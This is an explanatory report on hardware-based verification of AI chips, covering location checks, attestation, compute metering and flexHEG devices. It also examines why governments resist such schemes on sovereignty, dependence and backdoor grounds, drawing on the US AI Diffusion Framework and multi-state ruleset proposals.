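# Why governments and companies resist hardware-based AI verification: sovereignty, privacy and perceived disproportionality

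## What hardware-based verification would do, and who has to accept it

Hardware-based AI verification uses features built into AI chips, or devices attached to them, to prove facts about AI computing, such as where chips are, what software they run or how much training they have done. Its most ambitious proposed use is in agreements between rival states. A government that limits its own AI development falls behind if a rival secretly carries on, so it may refuse any limit unless it can check that the rival is complying. In a treaty between two powers, each would be both a prover, which shows that it is following the rules, and a verifier, which checks that the other is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes these two terms from computer security.

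Such treaties remain proposals, and much of the engineering so far serves the narrower purpose of enforcing US export controls on advanced AI chips. US officials want to know whether exported chips stay where the buyer said they would. Under either a treaty or export controls, the verifier does not own the chips and depends on the cooperation of those who do.

### Why compute is the point of control

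Compute means the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. A rule on AI could target other inputs, chiefly data and algorithms, but these are information, and anyone who has one copy can make another. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, rests the case for compute on five properties:

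- It is necessary. The computing that goes into training the most capable models has doubled about every six months for a decade.
- It is detectable, because large-scale training needs big clusters of chips in data centres.
- It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical object.
- It is quantifiable. Engineers can count operations, and the European Union's AI Act already attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> of them.
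- It is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Production is also concentrated further up the supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that frontier AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the chips. A handful of companies could therefore put a verification feature into nearly every new frontier chip. Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it identified house only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

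These properties may not last. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that better algorithms reach a given capability with less computing, that start-ups have already trained mid-sized models across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that chipmaking may spread to more countries. The argument for governing AI through compute weakens as the training runs of concern get smaller.

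### Five mechanisms

Location verification estimates where a chip is from the time it takes to answer a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out the method. A server at a known place, called a landmark, exchanges a cryptographic challenge with the chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip holds, so the landmark knows which chip answered, and the landmark records the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

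D = 200 × T

Here D is the distance in kilometres and T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. If the reply comes back after 10 ms, the signal spent 5 ms going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Each additional landmark adds another circle on the map, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves little, since an owner can always add delay. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who wants a limit that nobody can beat must widen the circle in the example to 1,500 km. Internet traffic also takes detours. In IAPS's example, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km, though the cities are 7,500 km apart. IAPS's trials with real delay data suggested that, under the stricter limit, honest owners would fail to prove that their chips were close to a landmark perhaps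 more than half the time. A verifier can instead calibrate on typical delays, but then an owner with a private fibre line can reply faster than expected and make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Satellite positioning is far more precise, but attackers can fake its signal with about $200 of equipment, and the signal often does not reach inside a data centre.

Timing can still narrow the possibilities considerably. In a test in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), round-trip times ruled out 9 of 11 decoy data-centre sites around the world and accepted the true one. The chip's identity is the weaker point, because an owner who extracts the secret key can leave a decoy to answer the landmark and move the real chip elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose replacing the key with tiny manufacturing differences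 that show up when a chip runs a certain program. Among 24 Nvidia H200 chips, their program picked out the right one 98.8% of the time from a single run and every time from the better of two. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the signal's travel time. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough by the formula above to hide a move of 2,900 km.

Location verification for AI chips is still at the prototype stage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 chip and says that Nvidia is developing its own version, reportedly to appear first on its Blackwell chips. It estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method cannot locate chips while they are being shipped or stored, because an unplugged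 chip cannot respond. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location verification on exported advanced chips.

Remote attestation is a chip's signed statement about its software or configuration. On the H100, the manufacturer fuses a key into the chip. At start-up, secure boot checks that the firmware, the chip's lowest-level software, carries a valid signature. The chip can then sign a report on its state, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the report is genuine.

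Confidential computing adds secrecy to this. It uses hardware isolation and encryption to hide a computation even from the operator of the machine. Suppose that a verifier has a secret safety test and a prover has a secret AI model. Baker and colleagues describe how the two could meet:

1. Both parties read the code of the program that will run the test.
2. Each encrypts its own input so that only that program, on that hardware, can open it.
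3. The hardware runs the program and signs the result.

The verifier learns only whether the model passed, and the prover never sees the questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Chipmakers did not design the feature to withstand attacks by an owner with laboratory tools, which limits how much either side can rely on it.

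On-chip compute metering measures how much work a chip does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a meter in a protected part of the chip tracks clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and the chip signs the count. A verifier can add up the counts from every chip in a training run and compare the total with a legal threshold. An owner could leave some chips out, so metering also needs a way to establish which chips were connected.

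The cheapest way to build a meter is to adapt the performance counters that the H100 already has. Engineers added them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. A more ambitious design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for protection against physical attack, and nobody had fabricated the design by April 2026.

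External monitors measure the chip from outside instead of relying on its own reports, so engineers could fit them to existing data centres. A tamper-detecting power meter records how much electricity the chips draw. If the declared work explains only part of the consumption, something else was probably running. Power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such a test would raise a false alarm. A bandwidth monitor, or network tap, records all or a sample of the data passing between machines, for comparison with what the declared work should have produced.

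*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a network tap that is meant to let a verifier check a data centre's traffic without reading it. The device sits where the data centre's network meets the outside world. It computes hashes of the data that pass, which are short codes that change if the data change but do not reveal them. The verifier receives only the hashes, and an optical splitter on the line to the verifier lets the prover see everything the verifier sees. The prover keeps the original data, and the verifier can later pick some hashes and require the prover to send the matching originals to a secured facility, which checks them without showing them to the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The tap would make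 it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, provided that inspectors make sure there is no other way out, but it would not prevent the work itself.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most comprehensive proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign it. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can pool their records, so a cluster of any size could support a single claim, such as that a model took fewer than a stated number of operations to train, without revealing the exact figure. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets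 inside, including the signing key, so the device can no longer produce a claim that anyone would believe. The circuit could also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the chip.

Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that every party can audit it. They are confident that some version is feasible, but they concede that early ones may not be secure enough. It is still unclear how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down.

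### Verification and enforcement

All five mechanisms can be limited to reporting facts, whereas an enforcement mechanism blocks or disables a chip. Baker and colleagues distinguish the two and point to nuclear non-proliferation as an example. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance but cannot switch off a reactor, and it refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

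Verification can turn into enforcement more easily in chips. A location check becomes enforcement if the chip stops working whenever its location cannot be verified, which IAPS calls region locking. A meter becomes enforcement if it counts down an allowance and halts the chip at zero. Under offline licensing, a chip needs a fresh cryptographic licence from an authority to keep running at full speed. In one version, its performance would drop to 1% of normal when the licence expired. The flexHEG design leaves enforcement optional. Its firmware can carry a set of rules, and anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could be given the power to write them. It could also block a chip that misses a regular firmware update, perhaps due every three months.

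Many objections to hardware-based verification, especially the fear that a foreign power could shut down a country's computing, apply only to enforcement. Supporters can answer them by proposing devices that only report. That answer is incomplete if the device's firmware can be updated, because an update could let the device block computation as well. Some treaty proposals also call for enforcement. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include kill switches, the same number that include on-chip verification.

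### How ready the technology is

Ansari's paper, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates the feasibility of each on a four-level scale. "Currently deployable" means that production systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear route to a product. The paper rates the mechanisms described above as follows.

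| Mechanism | Reporting facts | Blocking or disabling chips |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong tamper resistance | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Remote attestation and confidential computing | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D to resist a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | Requires R&D |
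| External power monitors | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI work | Not built in |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Requires R&D |

Ansari's main finding is that domestic regulators can manage with tools that already exist, such as cloud companies' billing records, while a treaty between rivals needs some of the least mature tools: on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and flexHEG-type devices. Physical inspection is the main exception, since it is useful for a treaty and available now. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, not the judgment of an expert panel, and secret work may be further ahead.

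Ansari cites an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Work begun in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. In Ansari's own sketch, chipmaking is no longer concentrated enough for such a scheme by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and 2036 in the optimistic one. Software methods could be ready sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put the lead time for timing-based location checks at two to four years, and by September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald counted them among the methods that could be in place in about one year.

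Experts disagree far more widely about whether hardware could ever verify agreements between hostile states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gathered estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to "total impossibility". The estimates probably vary so much because people have different attackers in mind. Ansari argues that existing techniques can in principle stop a company that tampers with firmware to avoid a reporting duty. A state laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits, but could hardly do so to thousands of chips one by one. On this view, the sensible standard for a treaty is hardware that shows inspectors evidence of tampering, which is a lower bar than hardware that nobody can break.

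### Who has to agree

Better engineering would not put any of this into use without the consent of several parties, and each would give something up.

Companies design and make the chips chiefly in the United States and Taiwan, with South Korea supplying memory and the Netherlands supplying machinery. These states would have to order or allow changes to their most valuable exports. Under a treaty, they would also have to open their data centres to checks and let a rival examine chip designs and supply chains enough to trust them. States that import chips would have to accept hardware on their territory that reports to a verifier abroad. If the scheme included enforcement, they would also have to accept that someone else could disable it.

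Chipmakers would have to spend engineering time, reveal some details of their designs and possibly accept slower chips. One hardware security specialist told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to trade performance for security. But O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if governments were confident they knew how chips were used, they might let companies sell them to more countries.

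Cloud companies would have to declare their large clusters, admit inspectors or monitoring devices, and, under a design like Cankaya and colleagues', store the traffic behind every hash for as long as the agreement required. Deployers, the companies and public bodies that run AI systems on their own or rented chips, would have to account for what they run. In Baker and colleagues' framework, the declarations for large-scale computing cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code, training data and usage data. Confidential technology would keep the verifier from seeing this material directly, but the material includes what the deployer's own users typed.

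## Sovereignty: who may monitor or disable a country's chips

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory and affairs. Some critics of hardware-based verification object on sovereignty grounds to foreign monitoring inside a country's borders, some to dependence on a foreign power that could disable the country's chips, and some to rules written by other states. These objections are often raised together, but they rest on different premises, so a design that addresses one can fail to address the others.

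### The three claims

The monitoring claim rests on the premise that a state decides who may inspect facilities on its territory. A verification device in a data centre is a form of inspection, because it sends facts about the facility to someone abroad. If the state has not freely agreed to this, it has lost part of its authority. The claim applies to every mechanism that reports to a foreign verifier: location verification, remote attestation, metering, network taps and flexHEG devices. Its strength depends on what the mechanism reports, since a signed message that a chip is somewhere in Poland reveals far less than a record of what a Polish ministry computes.

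The sovereignty objection is weaker when a government consents to monitoring, because signing a treaty and admitting inspectors is a use of sovereignty. The objection is stronger when a government accepts monitoring only because nobody will sell it chips otherwise.

The shut-off claim needs four premises:

1. The country's economy or government depends on AI computing.
2. Someone abroad can stop its chips, or withhold something they need to keep running.
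3. That party's interests or policies may change.
4. The country could not replace the chips quickly.

If all four hold, the foreign party can extract concessions with a threat it may never need to carry out. Ansari writes that remote disablement would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage" and that many states would refuse it, however well it worked. The claim applies to region locking, offline licensing, metered allowances that run out, and flexHEG devices that stop without a regular update. It does not apply to an external power meter, which cannot stop a chip. A device that only reports is a borderline case if a firmware update could add a blocking function. A state may also suspect that chips already contain a hidden switch, as China did when it questioned Nvidia in 2025.

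The rule-making claim is about legitimacy. States should have a say in the rules they must live under, but a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, could decide alone how much computing counts as dangerous, where chips may go and which countries count as trustworthy. The claim applies to every mechanism, including the mildest, since even a location check needs a list of permitted locations. Making the device more private or secure does not answer this objection.

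### The AI Diffusion Framework

The closest thing to a real test is the US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that the Biden administration released on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the AI market. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released the same day, said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

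The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips without restriction. "Countries of concern", China among them, faced tighter controls. Everyone else fell into a middle tier with limits on how much they could buy. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from a Washington think tank, compared the tiers to first class, coach and no ticket. The limits counted advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip):

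| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Buyers in the 18 allied countries | None |
| Small orders, such as a university's | About 1,700 GPUs per order, with no licence and no effect on the national cap |
| Ordinary buyers in a middle-tier country | 50,000 GPUs per country |
| The same, if their government signed an arrangement with the United States | Up to 100,000 GPUs per country |
| A company from a middle-tier country that met US security standards | 320,000 GPUs over two years |

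Two of these routes bear directly on the rule-making claim. To double its cap, a government had to align its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, describes this as a demand that middle-tier countries follow US export policy if they wanted more computing. Under the other route, a local company could obtain more than six times the ordinary national cap without going through its government, but Washington decided whether the company qualified.

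The framework also involved monitoring. According to *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, restricting sales everywhere and then granting exemptions gave US officials the leverage to make data centre operators track their advanced chips around the world and report on them regularly. Operators that ran export-controlled AI models in the middle tier had to meet further security conditions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of letting users reach a model's weights only through a narrow software interface, so that even an employee with physical access could not steal them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, allowed 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for some of the security conditions.

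Petrie and colleagues proposed that such conditions include hardware features. Besides location verification, they suggested a tamper response in case the government of an untrusted jurisdiction seized the chips located there. The circuit would react only to physical intrusion, and they want it isolated from the rest of the device so that nobody can trigger it remotely. It therefore wouldn't let a foreign government switch off the chips, but it would still weaken the host government's normal power to seize property on its soil.

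Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were placed in the middle tier. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Polish Institute of International Affairs expected no noticeable short-term effect on Poland, but thought the limits could eventually hold back its development of advanced models. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the restrictions would derail plans to train models on European supercomputers. Two members of the European Commission argued in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU should be able to buy US chips "without limitations" because it was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*,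 published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and of harm to national AI ecosystems.

These governments objected to their rank and to the limits on what they could buy. The Baltic ministers did not mention reporting or security conditions. The episode is good evidence that states resent rules written by others, but we can infer little from it about how much they mind being monitored, because the caps may have been the more urgent problem.

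On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that officials would not enforce the framework. One reason it gave, which middle-tier countries had also raised, was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The department never completed the repeal. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, left the rule legally in effect in May 2026, although nobody was enforcing it.

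In early March 2026, Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) described a draft successor that would have made foreign buyers obtain US licences. An industry source called it "diffusion 2.0". Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported its withdrawal on 13 March. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the draft would also have required foreign companies to invest in the United States, and officials were still working on new rules.

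This record supports the third premise of the shut-off claim, that the supplier's policy may change. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, called recent US policy "inconsistent and mercurial". The Trump administration had relaxed controls on some advanced chips and put a 25 per cent tariff on them, while Congress was trying to tighten controls through the Chip Security Act. The bill's location checks would combine foreign monitoring with a list of places that the United States had drawn up. Some of the reversals favoured importing countries, but a government that plans data centres years ahead still has to worry that the policy will change again.

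### Dependence on American chips and cloud services

Chatham House advised middle powers to be careful about basing their security on AI technology they do not control, and saw the growth of "sovereign AI" programmes as a response to US unpredictability. The British government has turned to industrial policy. Stan (2026), in *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms*, reported that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, would announce "strategic purchases" of semiconductor equipment from British companies to build a £37 billion chip industry and keep those companies from leaving for the United States.

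The language became sharper in July 2026, when Adshead (2026) wrote in *Data dive* that the United States had shown it could use an AI "kill switch", and described a wave of sovereign-technology measures from the EU and the UK. Days later, Saran (2026) concluded in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that the British government could not rely on allies. In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, Tinline (2026) applied the argument to defence, writing that American technology is the most advanced available but that using it means giving up sovereignty. Tinline thought Britain could develop its own capabilities without giving up its autonomy or the alliance.

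The concern also appears outside Europe. In a United Arab Emirates newspaper, Haefner's *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency* (2026) warned that decisions by overseas governments could cut businesses off from the AI tools they depend on. The article was advice to executives, not a statement of Emirati policy. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in China, examined a US programme that began inviting proposals for "full-stack" AI export packages three days after the draft licensing rule was withdrawn. It argued that the United States was now exporting its infrastructure and security standards along with its chips. On that reading, a country can end up following American rules because they come with the product, even if no export rule names that country.

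A government can cut off a foreign customer's access to an AI service with just a legal order to the supplier. A country that rents its computing from an American cloud company already faces this risk, and an enforcement mechanism inside the chips would add little to it. If a country has instead bought chips and installed them at home, the exporter can refuse to sell it more but cannot easily stop the ones already running. An off switch would remove that protection, so the objection to foreign shut-off is strongest for the countries that have spent the most on owning their hardware.

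Many governments that buy sovereign AI products may have less independence than they think. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) summarises a Stanford University report on the products that Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI sell to governments. The report found that buyers often remain dependent on US technology. They gain control over where the computing happens and which country's law applies, but not over the underlying technology.

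### Countries with little compute

Some countries have hardly any AI computing to monitor or switch off, and they object that a system built on compute gives influence to those who already have it. Ansari cites research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who distinguish a "Compute North", with the chips to train advanced AI, from a "Compute South", whose chips are better suited to running it, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Countries in the South are less able to shape how AI develops, and those in the Desert have little prospect of influencing it through compute governance. Ansari also notes that some countries see compute governance proposals as "AI protectionism".

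The Diffusion Framework capped each country's basic allowance at 50,000 GPUs, whatever its population. That is about 0.25 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has since counted worldwide, although the chips in that count differ in power. The White House could fairly reply that small orders were exempt and that most buyers, such as universities and hospitals, would never notice the cap, but this does not help a government that wants its country to train advanced models. The rule's fact sheet listed "keeping frontier training at home" as one of its benefits.

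Supporters of verification, including Petrie and colleagues, argue that it could narrow the gap by opening sales to countries that exporters now consider too risky. The framework applied the same principle by giving a much higher limit to companies that met its security standards. But the exporter decides how far to trust a given proof, and can change its mind. Poorer countries would be accepting monitoring now without a guarantee of access in return.

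### Verification without enforcement

The simplest answer to the claim that chips could be shut off is to build them without a shut-off switch. Petrie and colleagues argue that flexHEG devices configured only for verification would give states no coercive power that they do not already have. These devices would preferably not allow forced updates either, so that no later firmware could make a chip report to an authority or stop working. However, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that nobody could then force owners to fix a security flaw. A verifier would have little reason to trust reports from a device with a known flaw.

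Careful design can also weaken the claim that verification lets outsiders monitor a country's chips. Petrie and colleagues describe one version of location verification in which the chip contacts the landmark server without identifying itself, works out its own position and reports only that it is in a permitted area. In another, the chip delays its replies so that the measurement only just confirms that it is in the right region. In both versions, the verifier learns little more than that the owner is following the rule.

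A country can still be pressured if its chips have no off switch. Under export controls, the verifier's government also controls the supply of chips, so it can end future sales if chips are reported to have moved or a report is refused. Aarne and Petrie expect similar pressure under a treaty, with states that break the rules facing retaliation through other channels. Leaving out the switch mainly slows the pressure. If a country's installed chips keep working, it has time to negotiate or look for another supplier, which it would not have if they stopped overnight. The dispute over who makes the rules remains, because a device that only reports still measures compliance with somebody's rules.

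The usual model for verification without enforcement is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cannot switch off the reactors it checks. It tracks declared nuclear material, sends inspectors, and uses remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. Ansari stresses that it works with the consent of the states it inspects. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states accepted so much intrusion because they feared nuclear war. Without that fear, they might have rejected inspections as costly or as a violation of sovereignty. Finke notes that President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis ending in nuclear war at a third or more, and expects governments with a similar fear of AI to attach less weight to sovereignty. If this is right, the sovereignty objection depends partly on how dangerous governments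 think AI is, and better devices alone will not overcome it. But Finke infers the motive from history and does not test it against other explanations, such as pressure from the superpowers.

The comparison has limits because the agency is an established international body, while the verifier of AI chips could be a rival or the supplier itself. The agency's inspections also support a treaty with its own tiers, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Nearly every country has joined anyway, which suggests that states will sometimes accept unequal rules if they negotiated them and see a benefit. Countries in the middle tier of the Diffusion Framework did not negotiate its rules.

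### Rule changes signed by several states

Some proposals keep enforcement but try to share control of it. Aarne and Petrie mention an operating licence signed by the government of the country where a chip is meant to run. That government would then control whether the chip could run, which would protect the country from foreign disablement but give the government more power over its citizens. The licence also would not restrain a government that wanted to break the rules itself.

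Aarne and Petrie's more ambitious idea is a ruleset that several states control together. FlexHEG devices would enforce common rules, for example by refusing to train very large models that had not passed safety checks. They would accept new rules only with the right cryptographic signatures, so no state could change the rules alone. Aarne and Petrie see this as a gain for sovereignty, because a country that is falling behind in AI might otherwise be unable to stop a rival from building systems that threaten its security. The power to sign would give it a lasting say. The gain depends on who can sign, how many signatures a change needs, and what happens when the signatories disagree.

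**Approver vetoes.** In the basic version, a small group of major states or blocs act as approvers. The manufacturer installs their public keys in every guarantee processor during assembly, and an update needs all their signatures. Any approver can therefore block a rule aimed at it. The weakness is that the approver least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be. Suppose that each approver *i* will sign a restriction once it puts the risk of catastrophe at *t*<sub>i</sub> or more. If all *m* approvers share the same estimate of the risk, *R*, the restriction passes only when

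R ≥ max(t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>, …, t<sub>m</sub>)

Suppose three approvers must all agree to a restriction, and their risk thresholds are 1%, 5% and 20%. If they all put the risk at 10%, two will support the restriction, but the third will block it until the estimate reaches 20%. Adding a fourth approver can raise the highest threshold but not lower it, so larger groups tend to produce more permissive rules and take longer to agree on them.

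This result assumes that the chips start under permissive rules. If they start under strict rules, loosening those rules also requires every signature, so the most cautious approver decides when that happens. In the example, the restriction would stay until the estimate fell below 1%. States in a veto system would therefore have good reason to fight hardest over the first set of rules.

**Voting.** The main alternative gives member states *n* votes in total and requires *k* of them for a change. No single state can then hold up the rest unless it has enough votes to block. Aarne and Petrie put the blocking share at *n* − *k*, which is one vote too few. A proposal fails when fewer than *k* votes remain in favour, so the number needed to block it is

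b = n − k + 1

If a proposal needs 7 of 10 votes to pass, blocking it takes 4 opponents, since 3 would still leave 7 votes in favour.

The missing vote could matter a great deal to a state that thought it had negotiated a veto. If three great powers hold 3 votes each and the rest of the world holds 1, two of the powers and the remaining voter have exactly the 7 votes needed to impose a rule on the third. The uncorrected formula wrongly implies that each power can block any change. At most two states can each hold a veto under this scheme, because three would need 12 votes and there are only 10. Raising the requirement to 8 lowers the blocking share to 3, which gives all three powers a veto.

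Aarne and Petrie give an example of the risk to an outvoted state: a majority could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses, either over a political dispute or to force that country to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block decisions, which would bring back most of the problems of the veto system. Smaller states might prefer voting because it gives them a way to restrain a dominant power.

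**Expiring firmware.** Each firmware update would expire, after as little as a month in early versions, so that owners could not ignore new rules. A device without a valid update would lock down. The right to block new rules therefore comes close to a power to shut devices down. If the approvers cannot agree on the next update, every device stops, so any one of them can demand concessions in return for its signature. In the worst case that Aarne and Petrie consider, an approver that has secretly freed its own chips from the mechanism could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's.

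They also discuss requiring owners to prove which version their chips are running, under threat of retaliation. But a state could delay installing a new rule until its rivals had installed it, and briefly be the only one able to break it.

**Lifetime extensions.** To prevent a shutdown, a smaller number of approvers could extend the life of the current firmware, but that number is hard to choose. If one signature is enough, an approver can publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old firmware and running it in some of its data centres. If many signatures are needed, a few approvers can again threaten a shutdown to get what they want. With three approvers and two signatures needed, the formula above gives a blocking share of 2, so any two can threaten to withhold an extension unless the third meets their demands.

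Remote attestation would help expose an approver that cheated in this way, though the approver could claim that the chips had gone missing in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, which would prevent conflicting signatures. They leave the details to further research.

A device whose firmware expired could fall back on a baseline ruleset, a permanent set of simple rules, instead of locking down. These rules would always allow small computations, a guarantee that Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. Countries with little compute would benefit most, because their hospitals and ministries could keep working through any dispute among the great powers. The guarantee would do less for the great powers, which would be unlikely to accept indefinite exclusion from advanced AI research. A baseline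 ruleset would also be very hard to build into early devices.

A further safeguard would restrict what future rules may contain. Nobody has found a way to express a principle such as "no rule may disadvantage a particular state" in terms a chip can check. A system that only allows rules to be loosened is easier to build, but it would prevent states from tightening them in response to a newly discovered danger.

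Under any of these schemes, a state that found a way to break the devices could use its veto or blocking votes to prevent a repair, and would then be the only one free of the rules. Aarne and Petrie concede that this possibility alone could make a common ruleset unacceptable to key states.

They also acknowledge that keys would go to states with bargaining power. They suggest that smaller states could share a key as a bloc, though the bloc would then need its own voting rules. Some countries may have more to bargain with than their policies reflect. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared the positions of 47 countries and territories in the AI supply chain with 117 policy documents. Governments tended to name finished products, such as large language models, and overlook the materials, design, packaging and networking equipment behind them. Vietnam's firms are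 linked to one recorded position in the chain, but its territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. These positions are at most potential leverage, because hosting a factory does not by itself give a government control over what the factory makes.

Leaving such an agreement would be harder for some states than for others. Finke argues that governments prefer agreements they could plausibly leave, because their view of AI may change quickly, and recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. A common ruleset is designed to prevent sudden withdrawal, which is its main attraction. Aarne and Petrie note that a state able to make its own chips could still withdraw gradually by producing ones without the mechanism. A state that imports all its chips could not do this and would remain under the rules for as long as it used the hardware.

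## Backdoor fears: can a state trust a rival's chip?

A backdoor is a hidden way to access, monitor or disable a device without its owner's consent. Leaving an off switch out of a chip reassures a government only if it believes the switch is missing. A state that installs a rival's chips has to trust that a location check or a meter does only what the manufacturer has declared, because it cannot easily prove that the chip does nothing more.

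### Why a buyer cannot prove that a backdoor is absent

Testing can expose a backdoor but cannot rule one out. Suppose a designer adds a small circuit that halts the chip when a certain 128-bit number arrives. The chip will pass every ordinary test, because nobody will send that number by accident. A tester who tried a billion numbers every second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try all 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities.

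A buyer would struggle to rule out a backdoor by inspecting the chip. Chipmakers keep their designs secret, and an advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. Detailed imaging usually destroys the chip by removing its layers one at a time, so the buyer has to assume that the other chips are the same. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still need a good method for checking whether a scanned chip matches the code that describes its design. Even a perfect match would show only that the factory had followed the design, which could itself contain the backdoor.

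Anyone who controls the key that signs a chip's firmware, or can compel the key's holder, can issue an update that changes what the chip does, even if the chip was clean when it arrived. An owner who refuses updates also misses security fixes. Verification also requires the chip to send messages to an outside party. Many digital signatures contain random numbers, and a compromised chip could choose those numbers so that each message carried a few bits of stolen data but looked normal.

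Under a treaty, the verifier has doubts too, because it relies on reports from chips that the prover may have designed or made. Aarne and Petrie list interference with manufacturing among the ways a state could falsify verification. For a device to be workable, its owner must therefore be convinced that it does nothing extra, and the verifier must be convinced that it cannot send false reports.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

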